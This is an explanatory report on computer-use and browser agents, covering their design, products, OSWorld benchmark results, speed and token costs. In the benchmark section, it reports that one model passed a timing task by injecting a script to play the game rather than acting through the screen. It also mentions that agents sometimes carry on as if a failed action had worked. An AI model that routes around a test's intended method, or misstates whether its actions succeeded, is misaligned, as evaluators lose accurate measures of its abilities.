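# Computer-use and browser agents: speed, cost, reliability and security

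## What is a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out a task by reading a screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. A user describes a task in ordinary words, such as filling in an expense form or changing a setting, and the model attempts it through the windows, buttons and menus that a person would use. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works inside a web browser, often with the user's logged-in accounts. The approach is attractive because it is general. Nearly all everyday software has a visual interface, and much of it gives other programs no way to send it commands. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) presented an early model of this kind, which could operate buttons, menus and text fields without a special connection to each operating system or website.

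### One small task, step by step

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) studies how agents spend their time on tasks such as making Bing the default search engine in Chrome, which takes a person a few clicks.

The user types the request. The harness, which is the software around the model, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a left click on Chrome's menu button. The harness moves the pointer there, clicks, and takes another screenshot, which shows the open menu. The model replies with a click on "Settings". Some rounds later, the screenshot shows a list of search engines, the model picks Bing, and a last screenshot shows it as the new default. The model then replies in plain text instead of with an action, and the harness treats that as the end of the task. Each round of screenshot, reply and action is called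 a step.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, likens the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The model has no connection to the computer, so it sends requests to the harness, which is ordinary code that carries them out. The harness also resizes screenshots, waits for slow programs, reports failed clicks to the model and can stop to ask the user before a purchase. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, adds a cap on the number of rounds so a stuck agent cannot run up charges indefinitely.

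Newer harnesses can perform several actions after one look at the screen, which developers call batching. In the search-engine task, a batch might click the search box in Chrome's settings, type "search engine" and take a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run such actions in order and stop at the first failure, because if the click fails, the text goes into whatever field is active. Batching saves rounds, but the model can't check the screen between actions. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked, and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step worked.

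Researchers, including Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *OSWorld*, describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ; the computer then moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and yields a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The process is "partially observable" because an observation may not show the whole state. For example, a screenshot of a news site doesn't show which search engine Chrome is set to use, so the agent has to open the settings page to find out.

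### What the agent can perceive

The simplest input is a screenshot, which measured 1920 by 1080 pixels in the main OSWorld experiments. It works with any program that draws on a screen, but it doesn't show anything that appears after it is taken, such as a pop-up. Small text can become illegible when the harness shrinks the image, so Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action that returns one region at full resolution.

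An accessibility tree is a structured text list of the elements in a window. Software makers provide it for assistive programs such as screen readers, and agents can read it too. It may include elements that are not currently visible. Its size makes it difficult to use. Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree ran to millions of tokens, the units in which providers count and bill a model's input and output. They kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the elements that seemed relevant. Some programs also support the tree poorly.

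Inside a browser, the agent can use the page's structure, which is the browser's record of every link, heading and form field. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* attaches a reference to each element it reads from a page. A link might have the reference "ref_2", which the model uses to specify a click. If a banner loads and pushes the link down the page, the reference still works, whereas a click at the link's old pixel position might land on the banner. References fail for content that the structure does not describe, such as drawings on a canvas or a remote desktop shown in a web page, so Claude uses screenshots for those. OpenAI likewise offers developers one toolset for screenshots and another for reading page text and controls.

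Set-of-Marks combines the screenshot with the list of elements. Software draws numbered boxes around the elements on the screenshot, and the model chooses an element by its number. Xie and colleagues suspected that the boxes clutter screens with many elements, such as spreadsheets. Some tasks also require an exact point inside a box, which the box's number can't specify.

### From an intention to a click

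Grounding means turning an intention such as "click Save" into the right position or element on the screen. When elements have references or numbered marks, the model picks one from a list. When it has only a screenshot, it has to produce coordinates, and it can get them wrong even when it understands the task. In the search-engine run that Abhyankar and colleagues examined, a planning model correctly chose to open the list of engines, but a separate grounding model kept returning points near the tab bar. Other systems, including Claude, use one model for both planning and grounding.

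Clicks can also miss because of the harness. Anthropic limits the size of images, so the harness often shrinks a screenshot, and the model's coordinates then refer to the smaller picture. For a screen *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high, Anthropic's sample code multiplies both sides by

min(1, 1568 / max(*w*, *h*), √(1,150,000 / (*w* × *h*))).

For a laptop screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, the scaling factor is about 0.88, so the model receives an image of 1330 by 864 pixels. A button in the middle of that image is at (665, 432), but on the real screen it is at about (756, 491). If the harness doesn't convert the coordinates back, it will click about 90 pixels too far left and 60 too high.

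Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 actions. Most are things a person does with a mouse and keyboard: five kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, and pressing or holding keys. The others include waiting, taking a screenshot and reporting the pointer's position. In OSWorld, the model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python commands. Xie and colleagues added three special signals, for waiting and for declaring the task finished or impossible. The browser tool can also set the value of a form field directly, which a person can't do with a mouse and keyboard.

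### Where the agent runs

A desktop agent can work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Anthropic's reference version uses a container, a similar isolated environment, with a Linux desktop, the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice office programs. The agent can't access anyone's accounts until somebody supplies a login. In OSWorld's virtual machines, restoring a saved snapshot also undoes the agent's changes to files.

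An agent in the user's own browser has access to every account the user is already signed in to. That suits work on an inbox or a company dashboard, but it means that a wrong click has real consequences. An attacker also has more to gain from prompt injection, in which text or images in content the agent reads make it follow instructions from someone other than its user.

The third arrangement is a browser on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It has its own cookies and does not access the tabs, passwords or sign-ins on the user's device. When a site requires a login, the user enters the username and password in a secure form, and the model does not receive them. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent can reach more of the user's accounts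 as the user signs in to more sites. Some websites block such browsers.

All three differ from calling an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. To add a meeting through a calendar's API, a program sends one command with the title and time and gets back a structured reply. The program doesn't have to interpret a picture or click the right button, but somebody must have built the API first. OpenAI advises users of its cloud browser to prefer a connected app or plugin when one supports the task directly. Some websites now offer such commands to visiting agents, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* treats ordinary browsing as the fallback for sites that don't.

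### Products from 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take a screenshot and return the coordinates of points in it. Abhyankar and colleagues list Google's Project Mariner among the other early products. OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025 with Operator, a browser agent for Pro subscribers in the US. By July 17, OpenAI had integrated Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and was preparing to close the separate site, according to an update to its *Introducing Operator* (2025).

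In October 2025 OpenAI launched a browser, Atlas, with an agent mode in preview for paying users. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI invited people to import their saved passwords and browsing history. OpenAI later announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, described the move as a reshuffle that transferred the browsing functions to a new ChatGPT desktop app and the cloud browser.

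OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* now lists three plugins for the desktop app: Computer, Browser and Chrome. The cloud browser comes with ChatGPT Work on paid plans other than Go. Anthropic's computer use is out of beta, and *Build production agents with computer use* introduced the browser tool alongside it. Both tools have the date August 1, 2026 in their version names. Anthropic also sells two ready-made browser agents. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that Claude in Chrome works on pages the user already has open, while the browser inside the Cowork desktop app is Claude's own. Users can copy logins into the Cowork browser site by site, but the browser leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless users choose to include them. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* makes a similar distinction.

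| Product in late 2026 | Where it acts | Accounts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Computer plugin | The user's desktop apps | Those open in the apps the user allows |
| ChatGPT, Chrome plugin | The user's own Chrome | Existing sign-ins |
| ChatGPT, Browser plugin | A browser inside the desktop app | Sites the user signs in to there |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | OpenAI's servers | Sites the user signs in to there |
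| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Existing sign-ins |
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | A browser inside the desktop app | Sign-ins the user copies over |
| Claude computer use and browser use tools | An environment the developer runs | Whatever the developer supplies |

### The two OSWorld tests

Much of the evidence on how well these agents work comes from two benchmarks. OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu version of Linux, with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the Thunderbird mail program and the image editor GIMP. One application is enough for 268 of the tasks, and the other 101 involve several. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible because they require a feature that never existed or no longer does, and the correct response is to report that the task can't be done. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before needed a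 median of 112 seconds per task.

Each task starts from a prepared state, perhaps with a file already open, and ends with a script that checks the result. For example, to check whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data. Checking only the result is fairer than comparing the agent's clicks with a reference solution, since most tasks can be solved in more than one way.

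Two-minute tasks cannot show whether an agent can complete work that takes hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), released in June 2026, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The paper reports that this is 48 times as long as the older tasks, but the ratio is rough because the older timings came from students new to the software. In one workflow, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads a policy document, matches receipts in an email account against bank charges, finds an employee's details in an earlier report and asks the user about an inconsistency. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. A second AI model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

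The workflows run on 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. This keeps the test repeatable, because a live site could change its layout or block the agent from one week to the next. Real users can run into these problems, but the test leaves them out. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. The tasks did not come from recordings of people at work.

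*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores, a partial score and binary completion. Both are based on checks of each task's final state, with 27 checks per task on average. Most checks are scripts, and an AI judge using yes-or-no checklists decides about 12% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of available points that the agent earns per task. Binary completion is the share of tasks on which it earns every point. For example, an agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks, failing only the one for pressing "Submit", earns 0.96 for that task in the partial score and 0 in binary completion.

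## Why are agents slow at using a screen?

Before nearly every click, the harness sends a picture of the screen to a large AI model and waits for the reply, which takes far longer than the click itself. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that someone with basic computer skills would do it in under 30 seconds.

### Where the minutes go

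To find out what takes the time, Abhyankar and colleagues ran two open-source agents from 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark. Both agents divide the work among several models.

At each step, Agent S2 uses a large model (GPT-4.1 in this study) to plan the next action. A smaller grounding model turns the plan into coordinates, and the harness carries out the action. GPT-4.1 then checks the new screenshot to see whether the action worked, a step called reflection. Once per task, GPT-4.1 also looks up notes on similar tasks, which is called retrieval.

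For each action, GTA1 calls a separate large model, o3, four times in parallel to get four plans, then calls it again to pick one. If a planning call returns nothing usable, GTA1 retries it, with a limit of three attempts per plan, so a single action can take as many as 12 planning calls. GTA1 does not use retrieval or reflection.

| Stage | Share of Agent S2's time | Share of GTA1's time |
|---|---|---|
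| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | none |
| Judging | none | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieval | 3.1% | none |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Carrying out actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Screenshots and actions together took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's, so speeding them up would save almost no time. The published averages for Agent S2 add up to only 97%.

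Extra model calls can also make an agent slower without adding steps. On a task to create a remote-login account that could open only one folder, Agent S2 finished in 50 steps and a little over 40 minutes, or roughly 50 seconds a step. GTA1 needed 54 steps but took almost twice as long, because of its parallel plans and its judge. The extra time did have some benefit, since GTA1 was the more accurate agent overall.

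These exact shares are specific to two agent designs. An agent that relies on a single model doesn't wait for a separate judge, but it still waits for one large model call per step, which is why Abhyankar and colleagues argue that their findings also apply to single-model agents.

### Why later steps take longer

Steps late in a task took up to three times as long as steps at the start because the harness sends the task's history with each request. On step 10, the model receives the screenshots from steps 1 to 10, along with the earlier plans and the feedback on them. A language model has to process all of its input before it can start its reply, and this processing took up most of the time in planning, judging and reflection calls. Grounding calls stayed short throughout the task because the grounding model received only the current screenshot, and in Agent S2 its reply was always 12 tokens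 long.

As a result, doubling the number of steps more than doubles the time. If the first step takes 20 seconds and the time per step rises steadily to 60 seconds by the fiftieth, the run lasts about 33 minutes. It would last about 17 minutes if every step took 20 seconds. Providers can avoid some of the repeated reading through prompt caching, which reuses the processed form of earlier input.

Adding an accessibility tree can slow the agent further. Agent S2 needed 3 to 26 seconds to generate the tree, and programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice, took longest. The tree added thousands of tokens to each prompt, even though Abhyankar and colleagues capped it at 10,000 tokens.

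Slower steps might still be worthwhile if the tree helped the agent finish in fewer steps. In the one GIMP task the researchers tried, the number of steps fell from 49 to 17. In the one task they tried in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, it rose from 14 to the limit of 50, then fell to 10 when they also drew numbered boxes on the screenshot. With only one task per program, these results show that the tree can increase or reduce the number of steps, but not which programs suit which input.

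### Steps that achieve nothing

Agents also lose time by repeating themselves. In the search-engine task, GTA1's clicks kept missing the list of engines. The worst loop of missed clicks took 18 steps and 27 minutes, or about 90 seconds a step, and cost $8.47 in model charges. The planning model reported several times that the same engines were still showing before it abandoned the approach. The run's ten loops took up 72 of its 100 steps, and GTA1 reached the step limit without finishing the task.

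Abhyankar and colleagues then searched for loops in the tasks that GTA1 had failed after more than 50 steps. They counted two neighbouring steps as a loop if at least two of these four things matched:

- the text of the plan
- the text of the action
- the position of the click, to within 50 pixels
- the screenshot, with no more than slight differences

By this test, loops caused by bad grounding took up 66% of the steps. GTA1 recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37%, and ran out of steps in the remaining 9%.

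Because of the loops, the time shares overstate planning and understate grounding. When a planning model proposes the same correct click 18 times, the delay counts as planning time, but its cause is a grounding model that can't find the target. After the researchers reassigned the time in such steps, grounding's share of GTA1's total time rose from 2% to 12%, and planning's fell from 75% to 67%. GTA1 was also slow to recover from mistakes. It often took several steps to recognise one, and then tried new actions to work its way back rather than returning directly to the last correct state.

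### A score for wasted steps

Measuring how many steps an agent wastes requires knowing how many the task needs. Two graduate students worked out a short solution for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, checked each other's work and carried out the solutions to confirm that they passed. They counted steps first by treating each action as one step, then by treating each group of actions that an agent could batch as one step. An average LibreOffice Calc task takes 13.2 steps by the first count and 4.5 by the second.

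Abhyankar and colleagues used these counts to define the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES), which combines success with economy. For each of *n* tasks, let *r* be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, let *h* be the number of steps in the human solution, and let *a* be the number the agent took. Then

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) × Σ (*r* × *h* / *a*).

A second formula penalises agents that use many steps on tasks they fail. If *f* is the average number of steps in failed tasks and *S* is the step limit, then

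WES = WES⁺ × (1 − *f* / *S*).

For example, an agent might attempt four tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. It finishes one in 8 steps where the human solution has 4, and another in 24 steps where the human solution has 6. It fails the other two after 20 and 30 steps, so its ordinary success rate is 50%. The successes contribute 0.5 and 0.25, so WES⁺ is 0.75 / 4, or about 0.19. The failures average 25 steps, half the limit, which halves the score to about 0.09.

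Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 was the best of the 16 agents whose published runs the researchers scored. It finished 41.4% of tasks, but its WES was 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones. The paper's headline claim, that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, comes from dividing 41.4 by those two scores. The scores also include the penalty for long failures, so these ratios don't measure steps alone. In the example above, the same division gives 5.3, although the agent took only two and four times as many steps as a human on the tasks it finished.

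The penalty is also flawed because it depends on how long failures last, not on how many there are. Under the published formula, an agent that completed 99 of 100 tasks but failed the last after using every available step would score zero.

### How agents compare with people

In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) counted the steps five agents took on 226 tasks. They work at UiPath, which sells office automation software. The 136 simple tasks involve actions such as picking a date or choosing from a menu. The 90 complex tasks include copying data between sources and working in imitations of business programs such as Salesforce and SAP.

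People who had not used these programs before took an average of 5.6 steps on simple tasks and 41.4 on complex ones. At 1920 by 1080 resolution, the agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. Claude Computer Use 4.0 had the highest ratios, and UiPath's own agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the lowest.

The ratios for complex tasks may make the agents look better than they are. Agents completed only 9 to 19% of these tasks, while people completed 61%. If Cristescu and colleagues counted steps only in completed tasks, they mostly counted the easier ones. The study also found more grounding errors on larger screens. Claude completed 89% of the simple tasks at 1024 by 768 pixels but only 37.5% at 4K resolution.

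The people in the study averaged 10.7 seconds on simple tasks and 149 seconds on complex ones, or two to four seconds a step. Agent S2 took roughly 50 seconds a step in the remote-login task. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the time per step matters much more than the number of steps.

Agents are also slower than people when both are timed on the same tasks. In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed them on 113 tasks in programs that included GIMP, LibreOffice and the data-visualisation tool Tableau, and grouped the tasks into six sets by program and type of difficulty. Human experts averaged 11 to 48 seconds per task, depending on the set. Qwen-3-VL-8B, a small open model working alone, took 83 to 153 seconds, and OpenAI's computer-use-preview took 240 to 361. Agent-S3 and CoAct-1, which each coordinate several models, were the slowest, at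 about 10 to 21 minutes.

Liu and colleagues say agents take 5 to 50 times as long as an expert, but their own averages range from about 3 times for Qwen in one text editor to about 70 times for CoAct-1 on delicate LibreOffice work. The experts knew the tasks and had practised them, which makes the agents look slower by comparison. But the researchers also stopped every agent after 30 steps, which cut some runs short. None of these agents completed more than 10% of the tasks in any group, so the timings come mostly from failed attempts.

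Liu and colleagues identify two causes of delay. Agents make a new plan for every action, and they keep trying tasks they can't do. To address both, the researchers built an agent that explores a program in advance and records which procedures work and which fail. It then plans a whole task at once and stops early if the task depends on a procedure that failed during exploration. One version averaged 28 to 41 seconds per task, compared with 31 to 49 without the planner and 61 to 91 without early stopping. In this test, persisting with hopeless tasks added more time than planning step by step. However, the agent completed only about a quarter to a third of the tasks, so part of its speed came from giving up quickly.

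### When the screen changes before the click arrives

Delay can also make an agent fail outright. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to open a hotel's booking page and select a suite, but a pop-up advertising an $88 discount drifts around the page and gets in the way. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly locates the close button, but by the time it clicks, several seconds later, the pop-up has moved. In three consecutive screenshots from one run, the pop-up appeared at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right, and the agent noted that it kept coming back.

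The researchers call this a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots, and argue that more reasoning can't fix it. More reasoning would make the problem worse, because it takes time. But the limit isn't absolute, since in one run in their own audit, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the same pop-up and continued to the checkout.

*OSWorld 2.0* has only six tasks with a continuously changing screen. GPT-5.5 completed three of them, Opus 4.7 completed two, and three weaker models completed none. GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence that it can time its actions well. It passed one of these tasks, Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, by adding a script to the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. The script could keep up with the game because it didn't have to wait for the model.

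Ordinary software causes a milder version of the problem. A page may still be loading when the harness takes the screenshot, so the agent may have to wait. Waiting made up 13.9% of agents' actions in *OSWorld 2.0*. The test harness also pauses for three seconds after every action. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it performed one action at a time, so these pauses alone would have added about 16 minutes.

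### Are agents still slow in late 2026?

Most of these timings come from models that have since been replaced. The strongest evidence of improvement is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. It reports that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, compared with roughly 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours (96 minutes), so the agent now appears to take less than half as long.

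Some details make that comparison less certain. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, whereas the human median covers all 108. Its times come from "latency simulations", which it doesn't explain, so they may not have been measured in real runs. Astra also left some of the work undone, earning a partial score of 72.6%, and stopping before the end of a task saves time. The fall from 75 to 40 minutes is stronger evidence, because both figures describe the same tasks and OpenAI presumably used the same method for both.

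Long workflows may also suit agents better than short tasks do. They involve a lot of reading, which models do quickly, and an agent can do some of the work without the screen, so it can finish quickly even if it clicks slowly. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct commands.

The 2025 studies found agents furthest behind people on short tasks, but newer evidence on those tasks is more limited. OpenAI reports that Astra, with an updated harness, completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Mind2Web, a set of tasks from real websites. This figure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, and it doesn't include a human time for comparison. OpenAI also offers a fast mode that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price.

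OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* goes further and claims that the model can do many errands "faster than you can". Its demonstrations include finding a paediatrician, hunting for an apartment and booking an appointment at a vehicle-licensing office. According to a footnote, the times come from those demonstration runs and the clips are edited. The footnote doesn't mention timing people on the same errands.

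Early users did notice a change. *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* (Kim, 2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman telling reporters that computer use had been a "slow, painful to watch thing" and was now efficient. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but Kim, who had found ChatGPT Atlas too slow and clumsy a year earlier, reported that Astra handled his basic spreadsheet tasks easily.

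For models released since then, most of the available speed figures don't measure screen work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and that a fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. How much this helps a computer-use agent depends on how much of its time it spends writing. Faster writing would have done little for the 2025 agents, which spent most of each planning call reading. Abhyankar and colleagues expect writing to become the bottleneck as caching cuts reading time and models produce longer reasoning. If so, faster writing would help more.

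Long reasoning can cancel out such gains. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. Those tasks were a general mix and did not test screen control. An agent that waited four minutes at each of 30 steps would spend two hours waiting, so a developer would have to choose a setting with much less reasoning.

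OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. That should shorten runs if the number of steps stays the same, but it may not. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, although OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements to the models. The complaints concern the models in general, but loops were also among the main causes of delay in the 2025 screen tests.

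OpenAI still sees a need to improve speed. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), which describes a project with a maker of contract software, lists greater efficiency in specialised programs as part of the company's next goal. A fair test of the current models would time GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and people on the same short and long tasks, and would count only the runs that completed the task.

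## What does a task cost, and why do long tasks cost so much more?

Developers pay a model's provider for every token, with a higher price for the output the model writes than for the input it reads. Computer-use agents write relatively little but reread the task's history at every step, so a long task costs far more per step than a short one. For ChatGPT subscribers, OpenAI instead counts the agent's work against a usage allowance and sells credits for anything beyond it.

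### How resending the history adds up

Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the history, most of them for the new screenshot. The first request contains *k* tokens, the second 2*k* and the third 3*k*. Over *N* steps, the model reads

*k* + 2*k* + 3*k* + … + *Nk* = *k* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

tokens. If *k* is 2,000, a task of 30 steps uses 0.93 million input tokens and a task of 300 steps uses 90.3 million. The longer task has ten times as many steps but costs 97 times as much. Abhyankar and colleagues observed the same kind of growth when they plotted GTA1's spending on a task in the VS Code editor: the accumulated cost rose roughly with the square of the number of steps.

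Halving the size of each step's contribution halves the bill, but halving the number of steps cuts it to about a quarter.

### A worked example at current prices

Providers publish rules for converting images into tokens. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives a rule of one token for each 28-by-28-pixel square, counting partial squares at the edges as whole ones. A 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot is 69 squares wide and 39 high, so it uses 2,691 tokens. Claude models older than version 4.7 shrink the screenshot first and use 1,560. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* gives an example with 32-by-32-pixel squares and a multiplier of 1.2. By that rule, the same screenshot would use about 2,450 tokens.

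The screenshot takes roughly 2,700 tokens and the text another 300, so *k* is 3,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. If the harness resends everything at that price, 30 steps cost $5.58 and 300 steps cost $541.80. The last request of the longer task contains 900,000 tokens, close to the one-million limit for current Claude models. These costs leave out the model's output and the tool definitions, which add about 4,500 tokens to each request.

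Prompt caching makes the longer task much cheaper. On Opus 5.5, storing new input in the cache costs $5 per million tokens, a little more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs only $0.20. Each step then stores *k* new tokens and rereads the older ones at the discount:

cost = *kN* × (storage price) + *k* × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2 × (rereading price).

For 300 steps, storage costs $4.50 and rereading costs $26.91, a total of $31.41. Even with the discount, the cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and it exceeds the cost of storage beyond 51 steps.

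The discount also depends on timing, because Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes after each use. If the agent asks a question at step 300 and the user takes ten minutes to answer, the harness has to store the whole history again, and that step costs about $4.50 instead of $0.19. Developers can pay $8 per million tokens to store input for an hour.

The harness can also drop old screenshots and keep only the text from earlier steps. The table shows the input cost of the same two tasks under different combinations.

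| What the harness sends | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, no caching | $5.58 | $541.80 |
| Latest three screenshots, no caching | $1.50 | $63.87 |
| All screenshots, with caching | $0.71 | $31.41 |
| Latest three screenshots, with caching | $1.32 | $16.50 |
| Old screenshots dropped 20 at a time, with caching | $0.68 | $9.84 |

Deleting old screenshots makes caching less effective. A cache works only while the beginning of the request stays exactly the same, so when the harness deletes a screenshot, everything after that point has to be stored again. On the short task, deleting one screenshot at every step therefore costs more than keeping them all. Deleting them in batches avoids most of the repeated storage.

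Even without old screenshots, the text accumulates. In the 300-step example with three screenshots, each step adds only 300 tokens of text, yet text makes up about 85% of the tokens. A harness can also summarise the text, but the agent may then lose something it needs. Abhyankar and colleagues warn that discarding older steps carries the same risk. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed, and its coding product Codex now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session. In the *OSWorld 2.0* expense-claim task, agents lost exact reimbursement details as they moved between applications.

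Smaller screenshots also save money. A 1280 by 720 pixel screenshot uses 1,196 tokens under Anthropic's rule, less than half as many as one at 1920 by 1080. But if the agent misreads a single button, the extra steps can cancel the saving.

For long tasks, the price of cached input matters more than the input price providers usually advertise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.5, but with the same $0.20 price for cached input. With all screenshots kept and the usual 25% surcharge for storing input in the cache, the 300-step task would cost $35.91 on Fable 5.2, only 14% more than on Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists its Sol model at $5 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount that brings cached input to $0.50. The same number of tokens would cost about $73 on Sol, even though its advertised input price is lower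 than Fable 5.2's.

### What short tasks cost in 2025

Abhyankar and colleagues also calculated what GTA1 spent on its 39 OSWorld tasks, but their figures don't agree. The average in the text of their paper is $2.43 per task, but their cost table adds up to about $307, or $7.87 per task if it covers the same 39 tasks. The split between the planning and judging models also differs, at 87% and 13% of the cost in the text and about 84% and 16% in the table.

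The true average could be either figure, or neither. Both are high for tasks that take a person about two minutes, but lower than the $8.47 that GTA1 spent on one loop of missed clicks.

The table is more useful as a breakdown of the cost. The three models processed about 109 million input tokens and generated about 12 million output tokens. Input accounted for 69% of the cost. Input's share would have been higher if GTA1 had not requested at least four plans per action, because each plan added output tokens, which cost four times as much as input tokens.

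### What long tasks cost in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* reports an average cost for each of its 108 workflows, with a limit of 500 steps. Dividing that average by the share of tasks the agent completed gives the cost per completed task, including the money spent on failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, cost $72.40 per attempt and completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $351.

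The last column of the table divides that figure by 1.6 hours, the median time a skilled person needs, to give a break-even wage. If a person's time costs less than this per hour, it is cheaper to pay the person.

| Model and mode | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task | Break-even wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $220 |
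| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $115 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | $76.10 | 18.5% | $411 | $257 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | $35.80 | 13.9% | $258 | $161 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 | $168 |
| Kimi 2.6, single actions | $6.60 | 4.6% | $143 | $90 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single actions | $3.80 | 2.8% | $136 | $85 |
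| MiniMax M3, single actions | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $33 |

The break-even wages are probably underestimates, because agents mostly completed the shorter workflows. If the tasks Opus 4.8 completed would have taken a person 45 minutes on average, its break-even wage would be about $470 an hour.

MiniMax M3's low price doesn't include the time its user spends checking its work. It needs nearly 22 attempts for each completed task, and the user has to find out which one succeeded. At five minutes per check, that takes 109 minutes, longer than the 96 minutes a person would need to do the task. For Opus 4.8, the same checks would take about 24 minutes per completed task. MiniMax may also fail the same tasks every time, so 22 attempts at one particular task might not produce a success.

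However, the cost per completed task does not account for the value of partly finished work. Opus 4.8 passed more than half of the checks on an average task. A failed attempt may still save time if a person can quickly see what is missing and correct it, but it may not if they have to retrace the agent's work to find a wrong amount in a form.

### How much of the bill is input?

Input accounts for 92% of the $72.40. Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 224,000 tokens per task in the batched runs. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens, that output cost $5.60, which is the other 8%.

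Most of this input was material the model had already read. Opus 4.8 performed about 482 actions per task. Even if every action produced a new 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot, reading each screenshot once at full price would cost about $6.50. That leaves roughly $60 for rereading and for any new text the agent read from files and commands.

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) puts the newer Terra model at half the price of GPT-5.5. Terra costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so GPT-5.5 must have cost $5 and $30. At that output price, its 37,100 output tokens per task cost $1.11, about 4% of the $25.50 bill.

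OpenAI also advertises that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0* with 85% fewer output tokens. By itself, that reduction would cut Opus 4.8's bill by less than $5. The savings would be much larger if the agent also took fewer steps or carried a shorter history.

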